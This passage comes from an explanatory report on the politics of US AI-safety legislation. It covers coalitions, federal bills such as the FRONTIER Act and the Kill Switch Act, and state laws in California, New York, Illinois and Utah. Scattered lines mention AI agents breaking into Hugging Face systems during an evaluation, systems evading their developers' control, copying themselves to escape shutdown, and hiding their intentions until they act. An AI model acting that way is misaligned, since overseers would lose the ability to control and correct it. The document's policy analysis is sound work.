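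On a scale from no AI rules to a complete halt, Sanders on the left and Bannon on the right would both be towards the strict end, and investors such as Andreessen would be at the other. A moderate AI-safety bill could therefore lose votes from people who think it too weak and people who think it too strict, and each party could have members in both groups.

### Three bills, no majority

A hypothetical legislature has 100 members, of whom 70 want a federal AI-safety law and 30 are happy without one. They can vote on three bills. The first would ban superintelligence. The second, a licensing bill, would require developers to get permission from a new federal agency before training a powerful model. The third, a transparency bill, would require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents.

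| Group | Members | Ban | Licensing | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left populists | 25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small-government conservatives | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Centrists | 25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Content with no federal law | 30 | No | No | No |
| **Votes in favour** | | **45** | **50** | **45** |

The centrists reject the ban because they think it would give up valuable medicines and help China. The conservatives would accept a flat ban but not a permanent agency. The left populists think transparency is too weak, since a company could publish its plan and carry on as before. Seventy members dislike the status quo, but no bill gets a simple majority of 51, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

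The transparency bill fails because of an ends-against-the-middle vote, with 25 members opposing it as too weak and 30 as too strict. The 25 are left populists, who still consider transparency better than no law, whereas the centrists consider a ban worse than no law. If the left populists compared the bill only with the status quo, they would vote for it and it would pass with 70 votes.

Legislators sometimes reject an improvement because it falls short of what they want. Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, opposed his party's 2017 bill to replace the Affordable Care Act because it was not a full repeal, which put him on the same side as every Democrat. Refusing can make sense if a weak law would let Congress claim to have solved the problem. But for someone who thinks extinction is likely within a few years, waiting for a better bill is also risky.

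### Agreement without shared reasons

Allies can pass a law for different reasons if its text is narrow enough. The Take It Down Act passed even though its supporters disagreed about most other AI rules, and a law requiring an off switch might pass the same way, without its supporters first agreeing on a treaty with China. A religious conservative could support it to keep machines from ruling over people, a China hawk to ensure the military can stop its own systems, and an AI-safety advocate to prevent a loss of control that could lead to extinction.

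A narrow requirement may not do much by itself. An off switch only helps if people notice the danger in time and the system cannot prevent them from using it. Somebody would have to test for that, which raises the questions the declarations left open about which agency would do the testing, which systems it would test, and whether it could block a release. The bill could lose some supporters with each answer.

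Still, the signatories have more in common than a general dislike of AI companies. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio and Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals, endorsed both the statement and the declaration. At least in spirit, they therefore agree on these demands:

- no superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it
- human power to override AI systems and promptly shut down the powerful ones
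- independent review of highly autonomous systems, with authority to prohibit them
- legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases
- protection for children from manipulative chatbots, and labels on AI-generated content that could pass for human work

Congress could write several of these into law without settling the argument over China. Lieu and Moran's July 2026 bill on shutting down powerful systems covered much of the declaration's off-switch principle two months before Sanders and Bannon shared a stage.

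## Which federal bills have sponsors from both parties, and can they pass?

Several proposals on frontier AI have sponsors from both parties, including Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026, and any it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but Trump could veto whatever the new Democratic majorities pass. The sponsors mostly agree that developers should report accidents and let outsiders check their work, but they disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws.

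### Testing, lawsuits and off switches

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI to give the Department of Energy information about a system before deploying it (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). The department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers who did not comply would face fines of at least a million dollars a day, according to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

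Of Hawley's AI bills, this one comes closest to the extinction argument. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Under the text published by the U.S. Senate, the plan must cover topics including "scheming behaviors", self-replication and automated AI development, and licensing is among the possible remedies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomed the bill. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the department would have to consider nationalisation to prevent or manage superintelligence. Hawley's press release instead emphasises national security, civil liberties and protection for workers. The bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter showed no further action by June 2026.

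Two of Hawley's other bills rely on lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue over a harmful one as they can over a defective toy, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). His AI Agent Accountability Act, with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Crowell & Moring. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents it could afford to pay for, but it works less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, and even less well for extinction.

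The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems. Lieu and Moran introduced it days after the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Framework (2026), an AI policy podcast. Crowell & Moring says the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. A shutdown could stop a cyberattack from spreading, but it might not stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

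### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed bipartisan attempt to write one set of rules. Its main authors are Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research.

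The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its drafters therefore split it up. Eleven bills with most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November.

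The preemption clause narrowed a good deal in those seven weeks. The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said those included one in California that makes developers summarise their training data. The July bill would preempt state obligations on developers in only three areas (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports), so the training-data law would probably survive.

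But the July clause has no expiry date. People still confuse the two versions. At the December panel that Keith covered, Fiefia criticised the FRONTIER Act for a three-year clause that belonged to the June draft. Either version would replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Those are the state laws most directly relevant to extinction risk.

### What developers would have to do

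The July bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ total computing operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below it. The money is counted over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training such a model | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
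| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, even from models used only inside the company |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The bill therefore covers loss of control, but it puts human extinction in the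 same category as an event that kills 50 people.

The verifier would judge whether a developer has done enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. When the possible loss is extinction, the answer depends almost entirely on the probability. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives but has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is eight million lives, so the model fails the test. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives and the model passes. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability well enough to tell these cases apart. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the bill would leave the comparison to companies with a strong incentive to release their models.

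### The power to suspend a model

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This goes further than the Humans First letter, which requested approval before release, because it would also cover dangerous models that companies may use internally before they sell them.

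A verifier who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model with a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days, and a final order, which would last 90 days and require a written finding. Back to back, the two orders could suspend the model for up to 135 days before the government needed a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also challenge the order in federal court in Washington. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

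The federal government already stops models, but without such a procedure. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Trahan called the existing system "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Under the bill, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This would give companies some protection from arbitrary orders, but it would conflict with the Kill Switch Act, which would give a similar power to Homeland Security. Congress would have to rewrite one of the bills if it wanted both.

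The Secretary could also choose to do nothing. A president who thinks AI takeover is a hoax could appoint a Secretary who agrees, and the verifier could only refer the matter. Requiring a risk to be imminent is another weakness, because a system that hides its intentions may show no sign of danger until it acts.

Anthropic has been promoting a weaker version of this power. In October, Politico reported that the company had pitched lawmakers a draft bill with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries and a billion dollars. Its draft would make the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's, which the company has to obey. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty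 reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that AI companies could pay the evaluators who judge them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, because developers would choose and retain their own verifiers. To reduce this conflict of interest, the bill would require the government to license the verifiers and report to Congress each year on their independence from the industry.

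### Why safety advocates opposed a safety bill

Many groups that wanted federal safety rules opposed the June draft because it would preempt state law. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called this a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said it did too little to justify overriding the states. The AFL-CIO also criticised the preemption clause, while two technology industry associations supported the draft, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

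State legislators opposed this clause, as they had the 2025 ban. On 16 June, 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to drop it, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports. They expected the technology industry to "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

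House Democrats were divided too. The leaders of their commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu had been willing to work with Republicans before, on a bipartisan task force with Obernolte.

In 2025 the ban came with no federal safety rules, so opponents of preemption gave up nothing by fighting it. This time they had to decide whether new federal rules were worth giving up the state laws they would replace. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the June draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but that its preemption made it "net-negative as written". He wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than abandon it.

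The narrower July bill won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had questioned the June clause, called the new text the best proposal so far (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*). The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, called it the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill would give officials 180 days to write the main rules, so if it overrode state laws at once, developers could go half a year without either the state laws or the new federal rules.

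ARI still objected to the missing expiry date and warned that courts might apply the clause to state laws protecting patients and consumers from unsafe AI.

A single standard was part of the bill's appeal to its Republican sponsors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes him promising developers "clear rules of the road" and Franklin praising the bill for sparing start-ups. Subramanyam, a Democrat, called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass and get Trump's signature. In effect, the sponsors had traded audits and emergency orders for relief from state rules.

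### Trahan's rewrite

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. After the election, Trahan sought to change the deal. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. It would also expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement (the feedback loop in which AI systems build their successors) and submit to audits of it. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

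When a federal law sets a floor for state laws, it can be hard to tell which of the two is stricter. Suppose the federal law required developers to report every serious incident within three days, while a state required a report within one day but only when somebody had died. The state law would have a tighter deadline but cover fewer incidents. A court could keep the state's deadline, strike it down or compare the two laws as a whole. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Companies would also have to comply with as many as fifty sets of rules, which is what they wanted a federal law to prevent.

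Although Obernolte is absent, at least one Republican supports a floor. On the same day as Trahan's summary, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy liked that it left room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards.

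Maloy sees a floor as a matter of states' rights, a concern she shares with several opponents of the 2025 ban. But she has endorsed only an outline. Beyer said the three were still asking experts for advice on the text and working with the relevant committees. The name may also cause confusion, because Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency lead the testing of models.

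### A ban with no Republican sponsor

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, is much stricter. It would bar developers from training or modifying any system above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Individuals who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

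The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring also list the capacity to enter secured computer systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents had shown at Hugging Face. If a court decided that capacity alone was enough, the ban could apply to existing systems.

The Standard and Crowell & Moring list Sanders and House Democrats Casar, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona and Ro Khanna of California as sponsors. Neither names a Republican supporter. Bannon and other conservatives signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, but none of them sits in Congress. Republicans who distrust existing federal departments also seem unlikely to support a new one.

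Several Democrats want similar measures. Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Ansari wants a pause to top the Democratic agenda from the first day. By contrast, Maria Cantwell's framework relies on prompt reports of accidents, including loss of control, and Scott Wiener, a newly elected congressman from California, favours safety standards that outsiders verify. A bill like the FRONTIER Act would suit Cantwell and Wiener better than El-Sayed, who might have to decide whether to vote for something he considers too weak.

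### The Senate leaders' attempt

Unusually powerful senators took part in the talks that stalled before the election. On 30 July, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said that she and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would advance a bill on AI risk "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Cruz joined them. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce the bill the following week.

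*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, cites sources who said Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a large part of the motive for the plan. Klobuchar had announced the plan weeks before he resigned, so his warning can only have added urgency to work already under way.

The senators were close to a proposal when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Punchbowl, as relayed by the financial news service Newsquawk (2026). The evidence is thin, but a company with its own draft bill could plausibly object to someone else's. If the report is right, a firm that campaigns for regulation helped delay the only safety bill the Senate majority leader had agreed to sponsor.

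### Who would write the law?

In November, House members from both parties formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and it has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. As a voluntary group, it can recruit sponsors and explain a bill to colleagues, but ordinarily only a committee can send a bill to the floor.

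AI falls under many committees. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, with a second referral to Science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House version of the superintelligence ban went to Oversight and Government Reform. Nobody is responsible for combining their work, so supporters of a special committee want one group of members to learn the subject and deal with it as a whole.

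The objection to a select committee comes mainly from people who would lose power to it. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat likely to become Speaker in January, had declined in October to rule one out. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had backed a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position.

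A select committee might not speed up legislation. The House select committee on competition with China, where Beall testified about superintelligence, can investigate and recommend laws but cannot send a bill to the floor. An AI committee with the same limits would draw attention to loss of control, but Energy and Commerce would still draft the bills. Giving it full powers would mean taking them from the committee chairs who are now resisting.

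### Counting the votes

In the new Congress, if every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill, its sponsors will need this many Republicans:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

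The reported House results leave out three seats. If Democrats held all three, they would need 28 Republicans to override a veto instead of 31. In the Senate, sponsors would need another Republican for each Democrat who votes no because a bill is too weak or too strict. If five Democrats voted no, the sponsors would need nine Republicans to end debate instead of four.

Only three Republican senators, Hawley, Cruz and Thune, have worked on AI-safety bills seriously enough to count as plausible votes. Hawley has sponsored three AI bills with Democrats, and Cruz and Thune spent weeks negotiating with Klobuchar. Mike Rounds introduced a bill with Warner on AI and jobs, but that bill is weak evidence of his view of emergency orders for AI models. Rand Paul and Ron Johnson voted against the 2025 ban for reasons that would also lead them to oppose a federal safety agency.

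Even the three may not vote together, since Hawley fought the ban on state laws and Cruz wrote the Senate version of it. Floor preemption should appeal to Hawley but might lose Cruz's vote. Full preemption could win Cruz and lose Hawley, and it would also upset Democrats who defended the states. Trahan's rewrite makes a bill easier to pass in the House, where she no longer needs Republicans, but could make it harder to pass in the Senate.

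Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, so that they no longer needed four Republican votes, but they would still face Trump's veto. His administration has been sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. He might accept a bill that leaves the decisions to his appointees, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency power does, and he has said he favours kill switches. He is therefore more likely to sign Lieu and Moran's bill than one requiring permission to train a model.

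Public records don't show enough Republican support to override a veto. In the House, Republicans Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin, Maloy and Moran have each backed a frontier-AI proposal. Even if all five serve in the new Congress and vote to override Trump, the sponsors could still be 26 votes short. Co-sponsors may also abandon a bill once the president opposes it.

A president would have more to lose by vetoing AI rules if they were attached to the annual defence bill. When Trump vetoed that bill, Congress overrode him in January 2021, and many Republicans voted against him to protect military pay and programmes. For the same reason, Republicans who would never support AI rules alone might vote for a defence bill that included them. But the leaders of the armed services committees would first have to let the rules in, and a disputed AI clause is easy to keep out, as opponents of preemption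 showed in 2025.

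## Have the states built the coalition that Congress lacks?

The states have only partly built the coalition that Congress lacks. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic AI risk with Republican votes, but Democrats run all three states. In Republican-run Utah, a similar bill won unanimous support in committee, then died after the White House sent a one-sentence memo.

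### Three laws from one template

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk by about the same scale of harm as the FRONTIER Act, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish a "framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They also may not punish employees who report a serious danger, according to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 53*.

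New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as versions of the same template. Illinois made the largest addition, a yearly audit by an outside firm.

| Law | Core duty | Highest penalty | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million | None |
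| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, and a report before each new model; report serious incidents | $3 million per violation | Yearly, from 2028 |

The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above California's revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The duty to publish may matter more, because it lets employees, journalists and rivals see when a company breaks its own rules.

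California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, so the law addresses part of the extinction argument. But it did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's agents acted during an "evaluation phase" designed to draw out bad behaviour. None of the three laws lets officials suspend a dangerous model, a power the FRONTIER Act would give them.

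### How Republicans voted in Democratic states

The California Senate first approved SB 53 in May 2025 by 37 votes to 0. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists all ten Republican senators among those in favor. But they were voting on a much smaller bill, because legislators added most of the duties on developers over the summer. In July the bill was still titled "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", according to FastDemocracy's *CalCompute*. CalCompute is a planned public computing cluster.

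The fuller bill did worse with Republicans. On 12 September the Assembly passed it 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 55 Democrats and four Republicans as supporters. The Republicans were Diane Dixon, Kate Sanchez, Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson; the other 16 voted no or did not vote. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so the totals are consistent with a vote almost entirely on party lines, though a few Republicans could have voted yes.

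Illinois turned out very differently. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House in May 2026. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives must have voted yes.

| Vote | For | Against | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Senate, May 2025 (early version) | 37 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
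| California Assembly, September 2025 | 59 | 7 | 4 of 20 |
| Illinois Senate, May 2026 | 52 | 5 | At least 12 of 19 |
| Illinois House, May 2026 | 110 | 0 | At least 32 of 40 |

The Republican leaders of both Illinois chambers, Tony McCombie and John Curran, co-sponsored the bill. So did seven other Republican senators and two representatives. Senator Sue Rezin added her name the day before the Senate voted. Six of the other senators added theirs only after the House had passed the bill, when doing so could no longer affect the result. They presumably thought it would look good to voters.

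Lawmakers had also amended the bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit and what it should cover, protected companies' confidential information and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements without national standards.

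In New York, Republicans in both chambers voted for the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state later dropped the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote the act, later ran for Congress, and Leading the Future spent heavily against him.

### Utah's bill and the White House

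In 2024 Utah became the first state to pass a law aimed specifically at generative AI. The law required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former Google executive, wanted to go further, and in January 2026 he introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers of frontier models to publish public safety and child protection plans, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report safety incidents. It would also have barred them from punishing whistleblowers. PPC Land puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, the same as California's. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an article in the conservative Washington Examiner, stressed that the bill created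 no new agency and gave private citizens no right to sue.

Fiefia presented the bill largely as a way to protect children. On the House floor he spoke of a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He accused the company of ignoring its own safety protocols to release the chatbot two weeks early and beat a competitor. A promise to follow a published safety plan would cover both a chatbot that encourages suicide and a model that helps someone build a weapon, so the bill could attract people with different fears. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

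Curi reports that White House officials urged Fiefia to drop the bill in several conversations over about two weeks. They offered no changes that would make it acceptable. One person familiar with the talks said there was "nothing Fiefia can do" to satisfy the official involved. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. Its one-sentence letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda" but doesn't name any provision.

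Days later the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, Utah's term for putting it on hold. It never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts can be true, since a sponsor has little to gain by pressing for a vote his own leaders won't allow.

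The timing suggests that the memo killed the bill, as do the remarks of the House Speaker, Mike Schultz, who said he could understand the administration's concerns about a state telling the federal government what to do on national security. But some of Utah's leaders may already have had doubts. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, reports that they opposed regulating how companies develop AI because they feared driving them abroad. Fiefia had told the committee that his bill did not regulate how companies develop AI. Nobody on the committee had voted against the bill, so it would probably have at least reached a final vote in the House if the White House had not intervened.

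The intervention surprised people who had read Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The law firm Mintz (2026) points out that the order appeared to leave room for a child safety exemption, and Colorado was the only state it named. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking a compromise with Republican states. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already criticised California's law for adding to a patchwork of state rules. The administration may have worried that if a Republican state adopted a similar law, such rules would be harder to dismiss as a Democratic project.

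Parents who had lost children to online harms wrote to Utah's leaders to defend the bill. They called it "the bare minimum" and complained that unelected officials in Washington had not earned the authority to kill it. The complaint was awkward for a party that had just defended states' rights against Congress, but the leaders did not bring the bill back.

They did support another of Fiefia's bills in the same weeks. His Companion Chatbot Safety Act would make chatbots remind children every hour that they are not talking to a person, and would ban content that promotes suicide or sexual behaviour to minors. It cleared the House, and Schultz said the chamber would "for sure" move forward with it. The two bills went before the same chamber, but they differed in both their subject and whether the White House objected, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

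As of December 2026, Fiefia planned to reintroduce his transparency bill in the coming session. According to Keith, Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. They want to do this without expanding government. If the new bill required audits, it would be stricter than the one the White House called unfixable.

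### What Texas and Florida regulated instead

Texas also has a broad AI law, but it deals with different dangers. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, written by Republican Giovanni Capriglione, in June 2025. It bans developing or deploying AI intended to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully or produce child sexual abuse material. It also sets rules for the government's use of AI.

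These prohibitions depend on what a developer or user intends. They can punish someone who builds a tool for blackmail, but not a company that loses control of its model, because the company did not intend the result. A law aimed at loss of control has to require precautions, as the California template does.

In Florida, Ron DeSantis talked of AI supplanting humans, but his proposals of December 2025 were more modest. They would have given parents more control over children's use of chatbots, restricted AI in therapy and limited the burden of data centres on communities. A religious conservative who fears for human dignity might support all of these measures, but none would require a frontier developer to test whether its models could escape its control.

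Texas and Florida therefore regulated, or tried to regulate, harms that parents and consumers can recognise. According to Curi, in early 2026 other Republican-led states were pursuing transparency measures closer to Utah's, so Fiefia was not alone among Republican legislators. But Illinois was only the third state to adopt a comprehensive frontier AI law, and the first two were also Democratic.

### Less partisan, or less demanding?

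One possible explanation for the Republican votes is that state politics is less partisan than politics in Washington. State legislators appear before national television audiences less often, and hundreds from both parties had already signed letters against federal preemption. The unanimous committee vote in Utah and the 110 to 0 vote in Illinois fit this explanation. Another possible explanation is that sponsors weakened the laws until hardly anyone objected.

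California provides the best evidence of weakening. In 2024 its legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required companies to test expensive models for their ability to cause critical harm. The Assembly vote was 48 to 15 (CalMatters, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and appointed a group of experts, whose work led to SB 53. Legislators then softened SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept assessments of internal models out of public view. They also dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added in July.

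Hindustan Times reports that the California and New York laws would both have carried higher penalties and exposed companies to more liability without opposition from industry groups such as Leading the Future.

These cuts did not win over many Republicans. The Assembly committee approved the version with audits with no votes against, though several members did not vote. After the cuts, seven Assembly members and eight senators opposed the bill. Illinois then restored the audits in its own bill, set the maximum fine at three times California's, and passed the bill unanimously in the House. If Republicans were mainly voting for weak laws, California's bill should have done better than Illinois's. California's cuts were more likely meant to satisfy the companies and a governor who had vetoed the previous bill.

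Still, all three laws are mild compared with what many safety advocates want. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and in Illinois an auditor checks whether they complied with them. A developer could pass the audit by following a poor framework. The companies' position probably influenced Republicans too. Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to back California's law, but both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. A pro-business legislator has less reason to oppose a rule that two of the companies it regulates have endorsed.

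Neither explanation fully accounts for Utah. Fiefia's bill was about as mild as California's and had support from both parties, yet it failed. Utah differed in that Republicans controlled the outcome. In Illinois, Democrats had enough votes to pass their bill alone, so the White House would have achieved little by lobbying the Republican minority. A Republican there could vote yes, please worried constituents and bear little responsibility for a new regulation. In Utah, the White House could stop the bill by persuading a few Republican leaders.

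This would explain why Republicans can vote for a Democratic frontier-safety bill more easily than they can pass their own. But it is a guess based mostly on one failed bill, and it doesn't explain California, where Republicans were just as powerless but most withheld their votes. OpenAI's support in Illinois may be part of the difference, and the eight months between the votes may be another part, because Trump's order and the fight in Utah made state AI law a more prominent issue among Republicans during that time.

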